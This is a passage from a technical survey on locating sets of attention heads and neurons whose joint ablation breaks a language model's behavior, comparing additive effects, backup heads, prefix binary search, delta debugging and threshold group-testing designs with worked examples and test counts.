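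The effects were roughly additive. The sum of the members' single effects explained 84 to 90 percent of the variance in the subsets' effects, with slopes of about 0.8, meaning that subsets had somewhat less effect than the sum. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted strongly, but the threshold was demanding. Yavuz required an interaction to be at least three times the numerical noise, which reached as much as 0.5 logits, so in the noisiest case an interaction of 1.4 logits would not have counted. The slopes below one also suggest that many weak interactions lie below the threshold.

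The selection of the twelve neurons is a more serious limitation. Six had the largest effects when ablated alone, and the other six had the largest gradient-based estimates among the rest. Both criteria use the intact model, where a dormant backup can score zero on both, as the construction with q and b shows. The selection therefore tends to exclude the neurons that would make effects non-additive. Yavuz acknowledges that it may miss neurons that act only in combination. The minimal sets Yavuz found are still minimal in the whole network, because minimality depends only on a set's own subsets, all of which Yavuz tested. It remains unknown how many other minimal sets exist and whether some are smaller.

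An additive group can still have a great many minimal sets. In a separate experiment, Yavuz zero-ablated twelve neurons in Qwen3-0.6B on questions about capital cities. Effects added up almost perfectly, and no pair interacted. Yet between 15 and 306 minimal sets, depending on the question, were enough to produce half of the whole group's effect. (Replacing the same neurons with their values from other capital questions did almost nothing, so they probably carry no information about the particular city.)

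### Groups of heads in vision-language models

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They showed a model a blue strawberry and asked what color a strawberry usually is. To answer "red", the model has to use its memory instead of the picture. They kept only examples in which the model gave this answer and correctly named the color in the picture when asked. They then took a group of heads that activation patching had linked to the choice between the two colors and zero-ablated them at the last token.

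| Model | Heads in the group | Answers flipped by the whole group | Answers flipped by the best single head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 9 | 84.9% | 41.1% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 | 68.4% | 9.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 95.9% | 58.7% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 | 88.7% | 18.1% |

Ablating the same groups changed at most 7.5 percent of answers when the question was about the color in the picture, so general damage doesn't explain the flips.

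Different heads can flip different examples, so the last two columns don't show how often a joint cause is present. Lietzow and colleagues counted this directly for two models. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5 percent of the examples that the group flipped (about 124 of 145) were ones that no single head could flip. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3 percent (about 41 of 116), and one head accounted for 60 percent of the group's effect. The same task can therefore depend on one dominant component in one model and on joint causes in another, and researchers have to test a model to find out which.

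In the examples where ablating any single head failed to break the behavior, each minimal breaking set within the group has at least two heads. Lietzow and colleagues didn't search for smaller subsets that would also break it, so for Qwen-VL 7B the size of a minimal set could be anything from 2 to 21. Even where the effect was spread across the group, ablating a single head lowered the margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points, which suggests that many heads each contribute part of the effect, rather than having no effect until the last one is removed.

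### Pairs that substitute for or depend on each other

A group's total doesn't show which of its members can replace each other. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, looked at this for ten heads of the John and Mary circuit. They kept each of the 1,024 possible subsets active in turn, mean-ablated the rest, and recorded the logit difference. Write w(K) for the logit difference when the set K is kept. For heads i and j, they computed

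w(K ∪ {i, j}) − w(K ∪ {i}) − w(K ∪ {j}) + w(K)

for every K made up of the other eight heads. A positive value means that the two heads are worth more together than separately. The largest positive value over all K is the pair's synergy. A negative value means that one head makes the other partly superfluous, and the largest such value, without its sign, is the pair's redundancy. Each pair gets both numbers because two heads can depend on each other in one context and substitute for each other in another, which a single signed score would hide.

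These names describe what happens when heads are kept, so ablation reverses them, as it does with the gates. Rearranging the formula shows that redundancy is the amount by which the effect of ablating both heads exceeds the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. Redundant pairs are therefore the candidate joint causes.

The clearest substitutes were a duplicate-token head and an induction head, which both respond to the repeated name "John". They had a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy. The strongest synergy was between the same induction head and the S-inhibition heads, which pass the information on so that later heads avoid "John". This synergy averaged 0.383, with a redundancy of 0.003.

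In Aghilar and colleagues' averages for the ten heads, synergy exceeds redundancy both among the three heads that promote the right name (0.272 and 0.165) and among the S-inhibition heads (0.200 and 0.039). These averages don't support their description of heads with the same role as mainly redundant. With 26 heads, including six backups, redundancy slightly exceeds synergy in both groups, and the share of all pairs in which redundancy is greater rises from 10 of 45 to 121 of 325. A study that omits the backups will therefore underestimate how much heads substitute for one another. These figures are all extremes over many contexts, so they show how strongly a pair can interact, not how strongly it usually does.

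Studies use the word "redundancy" for opposite patterns. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) uses it for cases where ablating two groups of components together has a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. In AlphaMed-8B, a medical language model, ablating selected attention heads and MLP neurons together had an effect 24 percent smaller than that sum. This would be expected if both groups belonged to the same path, since ablating either group would disrupt the path and ablating the other as well would add little. The finding comes from a single unreplicated measurement, and the other models in the study showed only small interactions.

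### Sharp conjunctions or gradual accumulation

Group testing for joint causes is easiest to justify if ablating only part of a joint cause leaves the score unchanged, not just above the cut-off. None of these studies found such a case. Even the backups in GPT-2 small respond gradually. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ablated the three primaries one after another and measured the average loss from then ablating one backup. This loss rose from 0.046 with no primaries ablated to 0.059 with one, 0.083 with two and 0.102 with all three. Scaling the primaries down by a quarter at a time gave a similarly smooth rise.

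Other models show the same gradual pattern. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The backups' contribution grew, while the heads that normally lower the score of copied words had lost almost all of their strength by the tenth removal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) proposes that the compensation is a fixed proportion already present in the intact model, and that zero, mean and resample ablation differ only in how much of it they release. If this is right, backups do not switch on at a particular point, and the cut-off alone determines where a joint cause begins. Yavuz's curves for the Lion King question also rise neuron by neuron, without a sudden jump.

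The evidence for gradual accumulation partly reflects how researchers choose components. Yavuz selected neurons with visible individual effects, and Lietzow and colleagues selected heads that shifted the answer when patched one at a time. Both methods would have missed a strict conjunction. The John and Mary circuit is the exception because earlier researchers had looked specifically for backups, and its joint loss was 1.9 times the sum of the individual losses. Strict conjunctions may therefore be more common than these studies suggest, but for now a rule based on accumulated loss fits the measurements better than a list of strict conjunctions.

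### How large and how numerous joint causes are

The studies allow rough bounds on the size and number of minimal breaking sets, always within the group that the researcher chose:

| Behavior and group | Size of the minimal breaking sets | Their number |
|---|---|---|
| Right name, 11 heads in GPT-2 small, cut-off of 2 | 2 to 11 | At least 1 |
| Two-step answers, 12 neurons in three models | Smallest has 1 to 8 | At least 2 for 17 of 28 questions |
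| Capital cities, 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, cut-off at half the group's effect | Not reported | 15 to 306 |
| Remembered color, 21 heads in Qwen-VL 7B | 2 to 21 in 124 of 145 flipped examples | At least 1 |

No study reports r itself. Yavuz gives only the smallest minimal set for each question, so the largest may be considerably bigger. The saved results are public, so anyone could compute r and s exactly for each group of twelve.

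Other small groups fall within the same range. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user), reports three heads that can substitute for each other. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tested every subset of groups of seven to nine neurons and found that the subsets that best preserve the model's prediction contain the same one or two neurons. A neuron in every sufficient set is a minimal breaking set on its own, so these groups probably combine a few indispensable neurons with several replaceable ones.

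Copying a repeated passage may depend on much larger sets of heads. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), ablating the five heads in each model that most clearly show the induction pattern destroyed between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of the model's improvement on repeated text, with the lowest figure in GPT-2 large. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads destroyed 97.1 percent, compared with 2.9 percent for an equally large set of other heads. Ablating the five clearest induction heads is therefore not always enough to break copying, although the smallest breaking set inside the group could be far smaller than 443.

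Minimal sets also vary in how much they overlap. For 11 of Yavuz's 28 questions, every two minimal sets shared at least one member. On the Lion King question in Qwen, four different four-neuron sets each produced "Simba", and all four contained the same two neurons. A search that stops after finding one set would miss the others, and a search for all of them would find the same two neurons repeatedly.

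The choice of design depends more on the number of sets than on their size. If effects add up, twelve single-neuron effects and one cut-off can describe hundreds of minimal sets, much as two numbers did in the election example, so listing the sets one by one wastes most of the tests. Listing is worthwhile when a few sets account for the behavior. To check which case applies before choosing a design, a researcher can ablate a few random pools of the strongest candidates and compare each pool's loss with the sum of the losses from ablating its members one at a time. This check misses dormant backups for the same reason that single ablations do.

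## Searching for one joint cause by repeated splitting

The halving search in the eight-head example failed because it stopped ablating heads 0 to 3 when it moved on to heads 4 to 7, so head 2 or head 5 was always running. The search should instead keep ablating every head that may belong to the joint cause until a test shows that the behavior disappears even with that head running. It then finds one complete minimal breaking set.

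### Searching through prefixes

We put the n components in any order and call the first j of them the prefix of length j. We assume that f is monotone, that ablating nothing leaves the behavior intact, and that ablating everything removes it. The outcome then changes from negative to positive exactly once as the ablated prefix grows, and a binary search can find where.

1. Find the shortest prefix whose ablation removes the behavior. Its last component belongs to a minimal breaking set, so keep it.
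2. Ablate the kept components alone. If the behavior disappears, stop.
3. Otherwise, find the shortest prefix that removes the behavior when ablated together with the kept components. Keep its last component too, and return to step 2.

Step 3 only has to consider components before the last one kept, because those components and the kept ones together are already known to form a positive pool.

In the eight-head example, ablating heads 0 to 3 is negative, 0 to 5 is positive, and 0 to 4 is negative, so the researcher keeps head 5. Ablating head 5 alone is negative. Ablating it with heads 0 and 1 is also negative, but adding head 2 makes the pool positive. Ablating only heads 2 and 5 is also positive, so the search ends with the right pair after seven tests.

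The result is always minimal. Let c₁, c₂, … be the kept components in the order the search finds them. When the search picks cᵢ, it has established that a certain pool is negative. This pool consists of the components kept before cᵢ and everything that precedes cᵢ in the ordering. Every component kept later also precedes cᵢ in the ordering, so the pool contains the whole final set except cᵢ. Since f is monotone, the final set without cᵢ is therefore negative. This holds for every cᵢ, and any smaller subset of the final set lacks at least one cᵢ, so it is negative too. The final set itself is positive because step 2 tested it.

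Each binary search takes at most log₂ n tests, rounded up, and step 2 adds one test per member. Finding a set of r components therefore takes about r log₂ n tests. In general, no method can do much better. Suppose that, for every pool, the states of some w components (ablated or running) are enough to determine the outcome. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) proves that finding such a set for a given pool then takes on the order of w log n tests in the worst case, even if the method may return a larger set than necessary. *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions* (Gupta and Manoj, 2022) gives a method that matches this bound.

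### Three hidden heads among 144

Suppose that the heads of GPT-2 small have the numbers 1 to 144 and that the only minimal breaking set is {23, 71, 125}. The researcher first checks that ablating all 144 heads removes the behavior. The next twelve tests are:

| Test | Heads ablated | Members in the pool | Outcome | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–72 | 23, 71 | Negative | A member is in 73–144 |
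| 2 | 1–108 | 23, 71 | Negative | In 109–144 |
| 3 | 1–126 | All three | Positive | In 109–126 |
| 4 | 1–117 | 23, 71 | Negative | In 118–126 |
| 5 | 1–121 | 23, 71 | Negative | In 122–126 |
| 6 | 1–123 | 23, 71 | Negative | In 124–126 |
| 7 | 1–124 | 23, 71 | Negative | 125 or 126 |
| 8 | 1–125 | All three | Positive | Keep 125 |
| 9 | 125 | 125 | Negative | More members needed |
| 10 | 125 and 1–62 | 23, 125 | Negative | A member is in 63–124 |
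| 11 | 125 and 1–93 | All three | Positive | In 63–93 |
| 12 | 125 and 1–77 | All three | Positive | In 63–77 |

Four more tests find head 71, but ablating heads 71 and 125 together still gives a negative result. Another six tests find head 23, and a final test confirms that the three heads are enough. The whole search takes 25 tests.

Finding any triple takes at most 28 tests: 24 search tests, three checks in step 2 and the initial test on all heads. Trying the triples one at a time could take 487,344 tests. The counting bound is 19, so the search isn't perfectly efficient. Test 1, for example, yields only about half a bit of information because its outcome is fairly predictable. If all triples are equally likely, heads 1 to 72 contain all three members only 12 percent of the time. Starting with heads 1 to 114 would make both outcomes about equally likely, but the researcher would have to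 know in advance that the set has three members.

The method is less useful for large sets. At up to nine tests per member, finding a joint cause of 16 heads can take more than 144 tests. In that case, it takes fewer tests to ablate all 144 heads and restore them one at a time, ablating a head again only if restoring it brings the behavior back. This takes one test per head, and Hadad and colleagues prove that such a one-at-a-time search also ends with a minimal set if the test is monotone.

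### Searching both halves at the same time

In the prefix search, each test has to wait for the previous outcome. Balkanski, Hanguir and Wang (2022), in *Learning Low Degree Hypergraphs*, describe a version called FindEdgeAdaptive that runs several tests in parallel. It divides the pool into two halves and tests both. If the pool contains a single minimal breaking set, there are two possibilities:

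- One half is positive. All the members are in that half, so the search drops the other one.
- Both halves are negative. Each half contains some of the members, so the search continues in both. While it searches one half, it holds the other half ablated.

For the triple {23, 71, 125}, heads 1–72 and 73–144 are both negative, so the second round searches each half with the other held ablated. It consists of four tests:

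| Heads searched | Heads held ablated | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1–36 | 73–144 | Negative |
| 37–72 | 73–144 | Negative |
| 73–108 | 1–72 | Negative |
| 109–144 | 1–72 | Positive |

Parts 1–36, 37–72 and 109–144 therefore each contain at least one member, while 73–108 contains none. The third round halves these three parts in the same way, and the search continues until each part is a single head.

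Every part contains a member, so there are never more than r parts, and each part takes two tests per round. At the end, r + 1 tests check that the set breaks the behavior and that no member is superfluous. Balkanski and colleagues give a total of at most

2r log₂ n + r + 1

tests in log₂ n rounds of halving. For three heads among 144, rounding up to eight rounds gives at most 52 tests, compared with 28 for the prefix search. But with the initial test and the final checks, there are only ten batches to wait for instead of up to 28 single tests. The researcher has to supply an upper limit for r, and the search gives up if it finds more parts than that.

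It can also fail if the pool contains more than one minimal breaking set. Suppose that among heads 1 to 8, both {1, 5} and {2, 6} are minimal breaking sets. The halves 1–4 and 5–8 are both negative. With 5–8 held ablated, ablating either head 1 or head 2 removes the behavior, because the partner of each is in 5–8. If the search picked one head from each half, it might choose 1 and 6, and ablating those two does not remove the behavior. FindEdgeAdaptive stops without an answer when both halves of a part are positive. Its final checks ensure that any set it returns is a minimal breaking set.

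The prefix search doesn't have this problem, because its proof doesn't assume there is only one set. This matters in practice because Yavuz found at least two minimal sets with no neuron in common for 17 of 28 questions. FindEdgeAdaptive is more useful as part of designs for finding several joint causes, which first look for pools that contain only one.

If the set is unique, one batch of tests can be enough to find it. Balkanski and colleagues also describe a method that runs one test with every component ablated and, in parallel, one test per component with all the others ablated. The set consists of the components that bring the behavior back when left intact. For 144 heads, this takes 145 tests.

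Fixed designs can do much better than that, because finding a unique set is equivalent to classical group testing. *Non-adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs with Queries* (Austhof, Reyzin and Tani, 2025) uses an equivalence of this kind. The equivalence is clear when each test is described by the heads left running instead of the heads ablated. The behavior survives if at least one member of the set is running, just as a blood pool is positive if it contains at least one infected sample. All the classical designs therefore apply, including those that fix every pool in advance. Splitting into thirds still takes at most 24 tests for a set known to have three members. However, a well-balanced test for three members leaves only about 30 heads running and ablates the other 114.

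### Delta debugging and QuickXplain

Software engineers have a similar problem when a long input crashes a program and they want to find the part that caused the crash. Each piece of input corresponds to an ablated component, and the crash corresponds to the loss of the behavior. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) presents an automatic method called delta debugging. Its basic algorithm, ddmin, cuts the input into two chunks, then tests each chunk alone and the input without each chunk. If one of these smaller inputs still causes the crash, ddmin continues with that input. Otherwise, it cuts the current input into smaller chunks. It ends when removing any single remaining piece would prevent the crash, a property called 1-minimality.

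Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, an earlier version of the paper, describes how ddmin reduced a web page that crashed the Mozilla browser from 896 lines to one in 57 tests. In the best case, where a single piece out of n causes the failure, ddmin needs at most 2 log₂ n tests. In the worst case it needs n² + 3n, or 21,168 tests for 144 pieces. In a small demonstration with three relevant pieces out of eight, ddmin needs 19 tests. The prefix search would need 11 to find the same three, and removing pieces one at a time would need only eight, since three out of eight is too many for pooling to help.

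ddmin needs its extra tests because programs often violate monotonicity. For example, a fragment of a program may not compile, and then its test has no clear result. ddmin still guarantees 1-minimality because it ends by trying to remove each remaining element on its own. If f is monotone, 1-minimal and minimal mean the same thing, so the prefix search gives an equally good result with fewer tests. If monotonicity is in doubt, the researcher can leave out each member of the final set in turn, which takes r more tests and shows whether the set is at least 1-minimal.

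A probabilistic variant, ProbDD, gives each piece an estimated probability p of being essential. It then tries to remove the group with the largest expected gain, which for s pieces with equal p is

s(1 − p)^s.

If the attempt fails, the estimates for that group rise, and the next groups are smaller. With p = 0.25, ProbDD starts with groups of four, then tries pairs, then single pieces. For three responsible heads among 144, p is about 0.02 and the best group has about 48 heads, the same size as when splitting into thirds.

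Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared ProbDD with ddmin on 76 benchmarks in *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging*. ProbDD needed 52 percent fewer tests and 27 percent less time, and the final inputs did not differ significantly in size. They also found that ProbDD's estimates rise by a nearly constant factor of 1.58 per round, so a simple counter performs just as well in their place.

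ProbDD doesn't guarantee 1-minimality. According to *WDD* (2024), its worst-case number of tests is proportional to n, and its result is 1-minimal if the other pieces don't affect whether a piece can be deleted. A line that defines a variable violates this condition, because it can be deleted only after every line that uses the variable. This example also violates monotonicity. In a monotone ablation test, a head that can't be restored now still can't be restored later, when fewer heads are ablated, so ProbDD would return a minimal set.

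*QUICKXPLAIN* (Junker, 2004) introduced a divide-and-conquer method for finding a minimal set of conflicting constraints, for example among the options a customer chooses for a product. *An Efficient Diagnosis Algorithm for Inconsistent Constraint Sets* (2021) gives the method's worst case as 2r log₂(n/r) + 2r tests and its best case as log₂(n/r) + 2r, where n is the number of constraints and r is the size of the set it finds. For three heads among 144, that is about 39 tests at worst and 12 at best. The worst case occurs when the members of the set are far apart in the ordering, so it may help to put likely substitutes next to each other. Chen and colleagues found that substitutes are almost always heads with the same function, which suggests sorting the heads by function where it is known.

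### When one outcome is wrong

In all these searches, later tests depend on earlier outcomes, so one error can make the result wrong. At an error rate of 5 percent per test, the chance that all 25 tests in the worked example are correct is 28 percent.

A false positive does the most damage. If ablating heads 1–72 wrongly appears to remove the behavior in test 1, the search never ablates head 125 again. Every later pool is then negative, so the search keeps head 72, then 71, then 70, until no heads remain. A researcher can catch this early by testing, after each binary search, the kept heads plus all heads before the most recently kept one. This pool should be positive.

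A false negative is easier to repair. If test 3 wrongly shows the behavior surviving the ablation of heads 1–126, the search wrongly includes head 127, then finds 125, 71 and 23 as usual. Ablating all four does break the behavior, and leaving each one out of the ablation in turn shows that 127 is unnecessary.

Errors are most likely near the end of each binary search, where the pools differ by only one or two heads. If effects accumulate gradually, as they did in most of the models described above, these pools score close to the cut-off. Repeating the tests with scores near the cut-off therefore reduces the risk of error more than repeating all tests equally.

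### A minimal set may not be the smallest

In the earlier example of a behavior that needs component C and either A or B, the minimal breaking sets are {C} and {A, B}. If A and B both come before C in the ordering, the prefix search returns {A, B}, which is minimal but not the smallest breaking set.

Finding the smallest set can take far more tests. Suppose that ablating any four of 144 heads removes the behavior, and that one particular triple also removes it, but no other set of three or fewer does. Only tests on exactly three heads can reveal the triple, because larger pools are always positive and smaller ones always negative. Each of these tests checks one candidate, so the search may need 487,343 tests. The prefix search would almost always return four heads instead, after about 15 tests. Gupta and Manoj prove more generally that finding the smallest set can take on the order of C(n,w)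 tests, even though w log n tests are enough to find a set of size at most w.

Knowing the network's weights doesn't remove the difficulty. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a multilayer perceptron has a set of at most u neurons whose zero ablation changes the output on a given input. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size, unless P = NP. Under standard assumptions, the problem remains intractable even when the network is shallow and u is small, and no fast algorithm can guarantee finding a set within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest size.

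These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the available evidence is against this. It is also still feasible to check by brute force that no subset of a group H breaks the behavior, as long as H is small. Yavuz did this with twelve neurons.

Adolfi and colleagues propose a weaker goal, a quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit is sufficient for the behavior and has at least one known member whose removal would make it insufficient, but its other members may be superfluous. Hadad and colleagues describe a binary search that finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about log₂ n evaluations, much like the first binary search of the prefix method. In their experiments on image classifiers, this search finished fastest but left larger circuits than removing components one at a time.

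Published circuits can have a similar weakness. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* shows that a circuit can pass common tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality even when a smaller circuit also passes them.

A practical compromise is to run the prefix search with several random orderings and keep the smallest set. Each negative pool also rules out all of its subsets. In the worked example, the negative result for heads 1–124 rules out 7,626 of the 10,296 possible pairs.

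### Joint causes that the search misses

Finding one minimal breaking set gives very little information about others. Once the prefix search has kept head 125, it never ablates heads 126 to 144 again, so it can't detect a set that includes any of them. ddmin had the same problem with the Mozilla page, which contained several tags of the kind that caused the crash. It returned only one.

After finding {23, 71, 125}, the researcher can check for other minimal breaking sets with three more tests. The first ablates all heads except 23, the second all except 71, and the third all except 125. If all three tests are negative, every breaking set must contain all three heads, so {23, 71, 125} is the only minimal one. If the test that spares head 23 is positive, there is another minimal breaking set that doesn't include head 23, and a new search among the other 143 heads will find one. However, each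 test ablates 143 heads at once, which may remove the behavior simply by damaging the model.

The ordering determines which set the search finds. The prefix search stops at the shortest prefix that contains a complete breaking set, so it favors sets whose members all come early. Junker uses this in QuickXplain, where the user ranks the constraints and receives a conflict among the most important ones. A researcher could likewise put the heads with a known role first to see whether they alone explain the loss of the behavior.

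When several heads contribute equally, their order determines which ones the prefix search returns. In the example with five heads that each add 0.6 to the logit difference, any two form a joint cause, and the search returns the two that come first. The other nine pairs are also correct answers, and the result doesn't show that the remaining three heads contribute just as much.

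## Threshold designs, for behaviors that fail once enough components are removed

A threshold design looks for all the components that share responsibility for a behavior, unlike the prefix search. It assumes that a pool is positive when it contains any t or more of the k responsible components.

Suppose that k = 6 heads in GPT-2 small each add 0.5 to a logit difference of 3, and that a test is positive when the logit difference falls below 1.75. Ablating any two of the six leaves 2, so the test is negative. Ablating any three leaves 1.5, so the test is positive and the threshold is t = 3. Every set of three heads is a joint cause, which gives 20 joint causes, and ablating heads singly or in pairs reveals none of them.

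### The gap around the cut-off

Damaschke (2006), in *Threshold group testing*, introduced the problem in a more general form with two thresholds. A pool with at least u responsible items is positive, and a pool with at most l is negative. If the number lies between l and u, the test can give either answer. The gap,

g = u − l − 1,

is the number of such in-between values. Without a gap, u is simply t and l is t − 1. Damaschke doubted that the model suits chemical tests, but thought it might suit experiments that switch factors on and off independently, such as knock-out experiments in cell biology. Ablation is an experiment of this kind.

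In ablation, the other heads in a pool can create a gap. A pool with three of the six responsible heads may also contain dozens of irrelevant ones, each of which shifts the score slightly. If the shifts total at most 0.2 in either direction, a pool with two responsible heads scores at least 1.8 and a pool with three scores at most 1.7, so there is no gap. If they can total 0.3, either pool can score above or below the cut-off. Pools with one responsible head still score at least 2.2 and pools with four score at most 1.3, so the thresholds are l = 1 and u = 4, and the gap is 2.

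With a gap, no search can guarantee the exact answer. But Damaschke proved that if k is at least u + g, enough tests always lead to a list that includes at most g irrelevant items and omits at most g responsible ones. In the example, suppose the researcher ablates every set of four heads and then picks a list that agrees with all the outcomes. If three heads on the list were irrelevant, a pool of those three and one more from the list would contain at most one responsible head, so it would test negative. But all four heads are on the list, so the outcome would have to be positive to agree with it. The list therefore includes at most two irrelevant heads. Swapping the list and the true set in this argument shows that at most two responsible heads are missing.

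This limit is tight, as shown by a wrong list that shares only four heads with the true six. A pool with at most one responsible head contains at most three heads from the list, and a pool with four responsible heads contains at least two from the list. Neither pool's result contradicts the list, so in the worst case the researcher can't rule it out, even after testing every possible pool.

The worst case assumes the most misleading outcomes in the gap. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Threshold Group Testing* (Chan, Cai and colleagues, 2013) treats them as random instead. In one version, a pool in the gap is positive half the time. In another, the probability of a positive rises steadily as the number of responsible items goes from l to u. Exact recovery is then possible with a small chance of error, because one more responsible item changes how often a pool is positive. When the rise is gradual,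 one item changes this frequency by only about 1/g, so the number of tests grows with g². Random outcomes are arguably the better model for randomly drawn ablation pools, where the shift depends on which other heads are included. Repeating the same pool on the same prompts doesn't help, because the same heads cause the same shift.

### Two ways back to classical group testing

If a researcher already knows t − 1 responsible components, adding them to every pool turns the threshold problem into a classical one, because one more responsible component makes the pool positive. This works for ablation. If two of the six heads stay ablated in every test, the score is 2, and ablating any one of the other four lowers it to 1.5. Every classical design then applies to the remaining 142 heads, and even ablating them one at a time would find the other four.

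Conditional co-ablation resembles this, but it ablates the whole primary set and measures the size of the effect. In a yes-or-no search, keeping three of the six heads ablated would make every pool positive, so the tests would yield no information. When there is a gap, Damaschke limits the added set to l known items. With l = 1 and u = 4, keeping one responsible head ablated lowers the thresholds to 0 and 3 but leaves the gap at 2.

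Bui, Chee and Vu (2024) point out in *Efficient designs for threshold group testing without gap* that a standard decoder (the procedure that works out the responsible items from the outcomes) wrongly classifies the items added in this method as irrelevant. These items are in every pool, so the outcomes carry no information about them. A researcher who found these heads in an earlier search can put them back on the list of responsible items.

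Van der Hofstad and colleagues describe another reduction, which puts t copies of each item into every pool it joins, so that one responsible item reaches the threshold alone. This doesn't work for ablation, because setting a head's activation to zero a second time changes nothing.

Moving the cut-off has much the same effect as duplication. With a cut-off of 2.75, ablating any one of the six heads gives a positive result, so classical group testing works again and the pools can be smaller. Moving the cut-off is the better choice if the score is continuous and a loss of 0.5 stands out from the other shifts. Threshold designs are mainly useful when moving the cut-off fails, either because self-repair hides the first losses or because the researcher can observe only a yes-or-no result, such as whether the model's final answer is correct.

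*Group Testing with Selectable Thresholds* (Tran, McMorrow and Scarlett, 2026) studies designs that can set a different threshold for each test. The method uses ordinary tests with a threshold of 1 to find nearly all the responsible items, then tests with higher thresholds to find the rest. If the thresholds can be as high as necessary, a fixed design reaches the counting bound for large n, even at densities where classical fixed designs need more tests.

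### How many tests a threshold search takes

Damaschke's adaptive method first finds t responsible items and then adds t − 1 of them to every later pool. To find the first t, it divides the candidates into t + 1 parts and tests every combination of t parts. Any t responsible items occupy at most t parts, so one of these pools must be positive, and the search continues inside it. The method takes on the order of (k + t²) log n tests. It is fully sequential, although van der Hofstad and colleagues describe it as a two-round method. Using the prefix search instead to find the first t items takes about t log₂ n tests, which removes the t² term.

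For the six heads, the prefix search finds three in at most 28 tests, and the size of the set it returns shows that t = 3. With two of those heads kept ablated, binary splitting finds the other three in at most 28 more. The total is at most 56 tests, and the researcher doesn't need to know k or t beforehand. The counting lower bound for finding six heads among 144 is 34 tests.

A design with all its pools fixed in advance can't use heads identified by earlier tests. Chan and colleagues solve this with reference pools, which are random pools sized to contain t − 1 responsible items on average. In the example, each reference pool has 48 heads, and about a third of the pools contain exactly two of the six responsible heads. Such a pool can serve as the added set without anyone knowing which of its members are responsible. The design combines each reference pool with many smaller groups. These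 combinations are seldom positive if the reference pool has too few responsible items and positive too often if it has too many, so the decoder can select reference pools by their rate of positive results.

About one reference pool in √t has the right number, so the design needs on the order of √t reference pools and k√t log n tests. Two rounds reduce this to k log n tests, because the first round identifies a good reference pool and the second uses only that pool. Both results require t to be much smaller than k, which isn't the case for three heads out of six. They also have large constants. For k = 6 and n = 144, the main term is about 3,500 tests for two rounds and over 100,000 for one round with a 5 percent chance of error. For six neurons among 36,864, the two-round figure rises to only about 7,500, so the method is more plausible for neurons than for heads.

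Other fixed designs guarantee the right answer for every possible set of k items. De Marco, Jurdziński and colleagues (2017), in *Subquadratic Non-adaptive Threshold Group Testing*, proved that such designs exist with on the order of k² log(n/k) tests for constant t, and only k^1.5 log(n/k) when t is half of k. They left the construction and the decoding open. Bui, Chee and Vu provide an efficient decoder, at the price of about k³ log² n · log(n/k) tests for constant t. Both results assume that the researcher knows k exactly. If only an upper limit is known, an efficiently decodable design from Bui, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2017), in *Efficiently Decodable Non-Adaptive Threshold Group Testing*, takes on the order of k³ log n · log(n/k) tests multiplied by

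(k/t)^t · (k/(k − t))^(k−t),

which is 64 for k = 6 and t = 3.

Fixed designs need far fewer tests if they are allowed a small probability of error. *Algorithms for Threshold Group Testing* (Coja-Oghlan, van der Hofstad and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-round design that needs a constant times k log(n/k) tests and has a polynomial-time decoder.

| Source | Rounds | Errors | Order of tests | Conditions | Efficient decoder |
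|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaschke | Fully adaptive | None | (k + t²) log n | No gap | Yes |
| Chan and colleagues | Two | Small probability | k log n | t much smaller than k; outcomes in any gap are random | Yes |
| Chan and colleagues | One | Small probability | k√t log n | Same | Yes |
| De Marco and colleagues | One | None | k² log(n/k) | t constant, k known, no gap | No |
| Bui, Chee and Vu | One | None | k³ log² n · log(n/k) | t constant, k known, no gap | Yes |
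| Coja-Oghlan and colleagues (2026) | One | Probability goes to zero as n grows | k log(n/k) | t constant, k known and equal to n^θ, no gap | Yes |

### The exact constant

Van der Hofstad and colleagues worked out the constant in front of k ln(n/k) for constant-column designs, in which every item joins the same number of randomly chosen pools. Let d be the average number of responsible items in a pool. For large n, the actual number varies from pool to pool according to a Poisson distribution with mean d. Let q be the probability that it is at most t − 1, so that the pool is negative, and let p be the probability that it is exactly t − 1. With k = n^θ, the constant is the smallest value over all d of

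max{ 1/H(q) , θ / ((1 − θ) · d · (−ln(1 − p))) },

where H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

The first term depends on H(q), the most information that one test can give on average. H(q) is largest when half of the pools are positive, and the term then equals 1/ln 2, the value from the counting bound.

The second term, as in classical testing, ensures that every responsible item affects at least one outcome. An item changes a pool's outcome only if the pool contains exactly t − 1 other responsible items. With fewer, the pool is negative either way, and with more, it is positive either way. Coja-Oghlan and colleagues call a test pivotal for an item if the item decides its outcome. If an item joins L pools, the probability that none is pivotal is about (1 − p)^L, which replaces 2^(−L) in the classical argument. The rest of the derivation is the same, with L = dm/k for m tests.

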